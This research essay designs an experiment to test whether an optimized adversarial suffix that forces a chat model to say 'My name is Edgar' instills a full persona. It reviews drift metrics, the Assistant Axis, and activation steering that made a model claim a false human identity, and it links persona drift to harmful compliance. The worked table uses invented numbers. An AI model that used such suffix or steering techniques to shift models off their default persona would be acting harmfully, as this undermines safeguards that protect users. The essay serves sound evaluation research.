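Suppose a search finds a suffix that makes a chat model introduce itself with "My name is Edgar". To test whether there is more to Edgar than this sentence, we first have to write down what he is like. Otherwise, we could count almost any odd reply as his. We might describe him as a grumpy night owl who keeps his answers short, distrusts cheerful people and repairs old radios.

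### Comparison conditions

The test runs the same conversations from several different starting points. Each one checks a different explanation of the results.

| Start of the conversation | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| No suffix | The model replies like this anyway |
| Random tokens, as many as in the suffix | Any gibberish has this effect |
| Plain instruction to play Edgar | The model can't play Edgar, or the questions don't bring him out |
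| Prefill of "My name is Edgar" | The sentence alone leads to the later behavior |

Random tokens are worth including because they sometimes changed answers on their own in the test with planted facts. The instruction is useful for comparison, because if even a direct request brings out little of Edgar, we can't conclude anything from a low score with the suffix. The odd phrasing in the P4 experiments showed that one wording of the instruction isn't enough. Li and colleagues tested their personas with five new wordings of the instruction on each of 50 new questions.

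The most important comparison is with the prefill, which gives the model exactly the same text as forcing the sentence and then deleting the suffix from the conversation. If the model behaves the same way afterward in both conditions, the sentence caused the behavior and the suffix only produced the sentence. If Edgar's traits are stronger with the suffix, something in the suffix is still affecting the replies.

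We can also keep the suffix and prefill a neutral opening, such as "Well,". If the model still sounds like Edgar, the suffix can bring out his traits without the forced sentence.

### Is a prefilled sentence the same as a generated one?

A prefill has the same words as a forced sentence, but the model may process them differently. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found that chat models' next-token predictions had three to four times lower entropy when the models continued their own text than when they continued text from elsewhere. The difference was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

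Asvin G. and Lindsey trace part of this to an internal signal for how unlikely the latest token was. "My name is Edgar" is almost certain after a good suffix but very unlikely as a prefill, and this difference could change the replies that follow for a reason unrelated to Edgar. To check, we can ask the model to begin its reply with "My name is Edgar", without describing him. The model then generates the sentence itself, and the sentence is likely.

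A model may also recognize the prefill, as Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes did in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, though it never denied writing its own text. At the end of the Edgar test, we can ask the model whether someone inserted text into its turn, then check whether the results change when we exclude the conversations in which it noticed.

### Questions the search never used

Next come the held-out probes:

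- Unrelated questions, such as how to descale a kettle. The model should answer them, but in Edgar's manner.
- Choices that reveal his values, such as whether to repair an old radio or replace it.
- Later turns, after the user has changed the subject.
- Repeated samples of the same reply, to see how often Edgar appears.
- A direct challenge, such as "Aren't you just an AI assistant?"

A description of Edgar doesn't determine what he would choose in every case, so we should keep only the choices on which the instructed Edgar and the usual Assistant normally differ. Each remaining choice then has an answer that counts as evidence for Edgar.

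Asking a probe question can change the rest of the conversation. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, avoid this by copying the conversation, asking the question in the copy and then discarding the copy. They used this to study how coding assistants change during long work sessions, with 25 probes, including "Do you prefer mornings or nights?" They also asked factual questions, such as "What is 7 times 8?", on which the session made no difference for 21 of 22 models. If the Edgar suffix changed answers like these, it would probably be disrupting the model in general.

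Their results also show the value of repeated samples. In a pilot with one reply to each of five probes, Claude Haiku 4.5 appeared to change by 0.60 points on a 0–3 scale after one step of the session. With five wordings of each probe, the change shrank to 0.24, and its 95% interval included zero.

### Asking who is speaking

The direct challenge can reveal a change that doesn't show in ordinary conversation. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), Fraile Navarro investigated an agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and one day began to refer to Paul as someone else. The agent's software had put Paul's description in the system prompt only at the start of a session, so later turns included the earlier conversation but not the description.

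Fraile Navarro recreated this fault in 40 sessions, each with at least one automated check-in before the user's next message. The agent failed in some way in 37 of them, for instance by treating the message as meant for Paul, but in none of the 20 sessions that kept the description. A follow-up tested 18 agents that had lost the description but seemed to have returned to normal after the user corrected them. When asked "who am I talking to right now?", only one answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that still had the description. These figures use scoring that Fraile Navarro revised after the coders disagreed, but the original scoring gave a similar result (0 of 18 against 15 of 17).

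Some agents that counted as Paul also mentioned the underlying model, with answers such as "Paul Opus 4.5 under the hood". Edgar could likewise admit to running on a language model and still be Edgar, as long as "I" still refers to him.

The Edgar test needs questions about both name and manner, because a model can keep its name while its manner changes. In six models that changed during the coding session, Ding and colleagues found an average shift of 0.09 on questions such as "What is your name?", compared with 0.42 on preferences and 0.63 on questions about the model's relationship with the user.

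A challenge may also bring back the Assistant just by interrupting the conversation. Ding and colleagues inserted a reminder that the model was an AI assistant, which raised its score for sounding like one from 1.54 to 2.91. But an exchange in the same format about unit conversions also raised the score to 2.00. The Edgar test should therefore compare the challenge with a neutral interruption.

### Measuring drift over turns

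One way to measure persona drift is to ask the same probe before the conversation and again at turn t. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, convert the two answers A₀ and Aₜ into vectors with an embedding model E, which places texts with similar meanings close together, and calculate

drift at turn t = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

An identical answer has a drift of 0. The area under the curve of drift against turn number is the total drift for the conversation.

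This measures drift, but not whether the persona was there to begin with. If the suffix produced only the name, the model might answer as the Assistant both before and after, and its drift would be close to zero. The score can also rise when Edgar expresses the same opinion in new words. Luo and Laban also warn of "echoing", in which one speaker gradually adopts the other's language and views. Our test should therefore use neutral user messages, since a grumpy user might be the only reason the model is grumpy.

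Ding and colleagues instead compare a real conversation with filler text of the same length and turn structure. A judge scores each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounds like the usual Assistant, and the drift gap is

Δ = average over the probes of [score after filler − score after the real conversation]

In the main coding session, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. The gap often appeared early and did not keep growing. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was already 0.68 after one step. Text from unrelated sessions had about the same effect, so the change came from the kind of text in the conversation rather than from one session's history.

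The size of the gap depends heavily on the judge. Across 57 sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, the main judge found an average gap of 0.17, but the averages from five judges ranged from −0.12 to 0.17. The judges agreed much more on which models changed more. In the Edgar test, we should use several judges and trust a difference between conditions more than any single score.

Even an explicitly requested persona tends to fade. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues assigned eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000, to seven models and continued the conversations for more than 100 rounds. They cut each conversation at ten points and asked test questions after each cut. The models' personality scores moved away from the characters' scores and toward the models' own scores without a persona. Personas faded more when users asked for things like recipes and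 travel plans than when they interviewed the character.

The instruction stayed in the system prompt throughout, and the conversations fit within the models' context limits. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews possible causes, including that the model's attention to the instruction weakens as the conversation grows. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work that found significant drift within eight rounds. We therefore shouldn't expect a suffix to maintain the Edgar persona indefinitely. A fair test compares the Edgar produced by the suffix with the Edgar produced by the instruction at the same turn.

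### The Assistant Axis

Drift can also be visible in a model's activations. Lu and colleagues looked for a direction that shows how close a model is to its default Assistant persona. They worked with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and derived the direction as follows:

1. List 275 roles, such as editor, gamer, ghost and hive, and write five system prompts for each.
2. Have the model answer 240 questions under each prompt, which gives 1,200 replies per role.
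3. Keep the replies that a judge rates as fully in the role, and average the activations over their tokens. This gives one vector r for each role with enough such replies.
4. Average the activations for the model's default replies to the same questions, which gives a vector d.
5. Subtract the mean of the role vectors from d.

The result is the Assistant Axis:

a = d − (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n

A later reply with average activation h has position h · a/‖a‖ on the axis. A higher value means the model is closer to the Assistant end.

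Subtracting two averages always produces some direction, even a meaningless one. Lu and colleagues got better evidence from an analysis that left out d, in which they searched for the direction along which the role vectors differed most. In all three models, this direction had roles such as consultant and reviewer at one end and fantastical or bohemian characters at the other. The default Assistant lay very close to the consultant end. At the middle layer, the direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the Assistant Axis.

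Moving activations along the axis also changed behavior. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to be a debugger and asked its name, it answered "Qwen". After they pushed its activations away from the Assistant end, it called itself Alex Carter and claimed over a decade of experience in software. A stronger push often made models sound mystical or theatrical. They also kept activations from falling below a typical position on the axis, which cut harmful replies to prompts that assign a bad persona by nearly 60% without hurting performance on their tests of ability.

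### Drift along the axis

To see when models drift, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the Assistant end when the user wanted help with coding or writing. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The users were simulated, but the pattern appeared with all three models that played them.

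The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The position may therefore reflect what the user has just asked more than any lasting state. In one conversation, practical questions moved Qwen back toward the Assistant end after it had taken on an assigned role. A question about descaling a kettle could do the same to Edgar, so every condition needs the same questions in the same order.

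The further a model's first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often the model complied with a harmful request in the next turn. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation (the squared correlations). Another factor is which character the model is playing. Lu and colleagues found "angel" and "demon" about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

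### Which character is it?

The axis can't identify Edgar because it reduces each reply to a single number. If activations had only two dimensions and the axis pointed along (1, 0), the Assistant at (5, 0) would have a position of 5, while Edgar at (1, 3) and a cheerful pirate at (1, −3) would both have a position of 1. A suffix that moved the model from 5 to 1 could have produced Edgar, the pirate, or no recognizable character.

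A model that has left the Assistant end may still retain part of the Assistant. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the features that are active in Gemma 3 4B when it answers normally, plays a role and writes a story. A core of features associated with the Assistant stayed active in the roles but not in the story characters. A pattern of active features typical of role-play could also appear with no role assigned, when a user expressed strong emotions.

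A model can also return to a normal position on the axis without giving normal answers. Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen 3 32B back toward the Assistant end after a long coding session. Its position recovered, but its answers sounded slightly less like the usual Assistant, dropping 0.24 on the 0–3 scale. Ding and colleagues tested only one layer and a few strengths. Lu and colleagues needed to intervene at several layers for their cap to work, which may explain the difference.

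The measurement may also work less well in some languages. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), assistant directions from languages with plenty of training text averaged a cosine similarity of 0.73 with the English axis, and those from languages with little averaged 0.60. Optimized suffixes sometimes switch languages, which could make their positions harder to compare.

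We could derive a separate direction for Edgar by averaging over the instructed replies, then check whether the suffix moves the model along it. That would distinguish him from the pirate. But *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) cautions that word choice and length can drive such averages, so a suffix that only made the replies shorter might seem to move the model toward Edgar.

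### A worked test

The numbers in this example are invented. In each of 20 conversations, the user first asks for the model's name and some everyday advice, then asks for advice on other subjects in the next two turns. We run every conversation ten times in each condition, so each score averages 200 replies. Exact match is how often the first reply opens with "My name is Edgar". We remove that sentence, and a judge who doesn't know the condition scores each reply from 0 to 1 for Edgar's traits.

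The last two rows show two possible results for the suffix.

| Condition | Exact match | Traits, turn 1 | Traits, turn 2 | Traits, turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Random tokens | 0% | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Prefill | 100% | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Plain instruction | 70% | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Suffix that forces a sentence | 100% | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Suffix that may bring out a persona | 100% | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

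Exact match can't distinguish the two suffixes, and it is 100% for the prefill by design. Of the four conditions meant to produce Edgar, the instruction has the lowest exact match because the model sometimes introduces him in other words. However, the instruction brings out his traits best.

With the sentence-forcing suffix, the trait score in the first reply is well above the baseline without a suffix. That score alone doesn't show that the model has adopted the Edgar persona, because the prefill has almost the same effect and both scores fall to the baseline by turn 3. The sentence seems to have influenced the first reply and then lost its effect.

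The suffix still scores 0.02 higher than the prefill at turn 1. If the difference between the two conditions varies across conversations with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error over 20 conversations is 0.1/√20, or about 0.022, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.03 to 0.07. The suffix might therefore add a little, but not enough to create the Edgar we described.

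The other suffix keeps the trait score close to the instruction's for all three turns, and far above the prefill's. If this suffix produces a persona, the remaining probes should agree. For instance, the model might make Edgar's choice 80% of the time with the suffix, 84% with the instruction and 30% with neither, and still answer as Edgar when challenged. The scores of individual replies matter too, because an average of 0.8 could mean that every reply scores about 0.8, or that most replies are fully Edgar and the rest are the Assistant.

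We could then delete the suffix after the first turn. If the traits disappeared, Edgar would depend on having the suffix in the conversation. If they remained, his own first reply might be sustaining them. In Fraile Navarro's experiments, none of the 20 sessions that had a rich conversation with a person before the description disappeared openly lost Paul, but those sessions did not include the question about who was speaking.

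Even the better result would not show the model's preferences when nobody prompts it to be Edgar. The instruction to be Edgar produces the same behavior, and that isn't evidence that the model already preferred to be a grumpy radio repairer. The suffix may be a scrambled version of that instruction. If Edgar asks for a quiet evening with his radios, the request fits the character and doesn't show that the model has this preference without the suffix.

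With no suffix, the condition closest to ordinary use, the trait score stays around 0.10. Under the persona selection model, a suffix could raise Edgar's weight to nearly 1 whether it started at one in ten or one in 100 million. The replies under the suffix could look the same in both cases, so we can't infer from them how much weight Edgar had before the search.
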